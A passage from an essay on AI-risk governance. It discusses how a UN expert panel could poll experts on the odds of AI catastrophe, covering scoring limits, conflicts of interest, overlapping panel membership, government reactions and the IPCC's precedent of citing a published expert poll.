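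Cooke's scoring is of limited help here because it rewards honesty only on the test questions, which analysts will check. An expert could answer those honestly, earn a high weight and then slant the answer about catastrophe, which nobody can check for years. Public declarations of interest are a crude remedy, but they would at least let readers compare estimates from experts with different interests.

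Overlapping membership is a milder version of the same problem. The overlap between the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report extends to the EU, whose panel also includes Bengio. The EU panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-wrote both the Carnegie paper and the survey of 272 experts. The field is small, and nothing suggests bad faith.

A panel that publishes alarming odds may also alienate the governments it wants to persuade. This worry has less force for the United States than it did a few years ago. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a POLITICO report that President Donald Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", so softer wording would be unlikely to persuade his government. By contrast, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, have backed an international body to monitor AI safety. China is a harder case, because it does take part in Bengio's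 report and might stop.

The UN panel also faces a legal difficulty, because its founding resolution asks it to synthesise existing research, and a poll of its members would be new research. It could let a university run the poll and then cite the published results. Climate scientists did something similar for sea level. Bamber and colleagues published estimates from a poll of experts in 2019, and the IPCC used them in 2021 for its case of a rise approaching 2 metres. Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, helped to write both the 2019 paper and the IPCC report.
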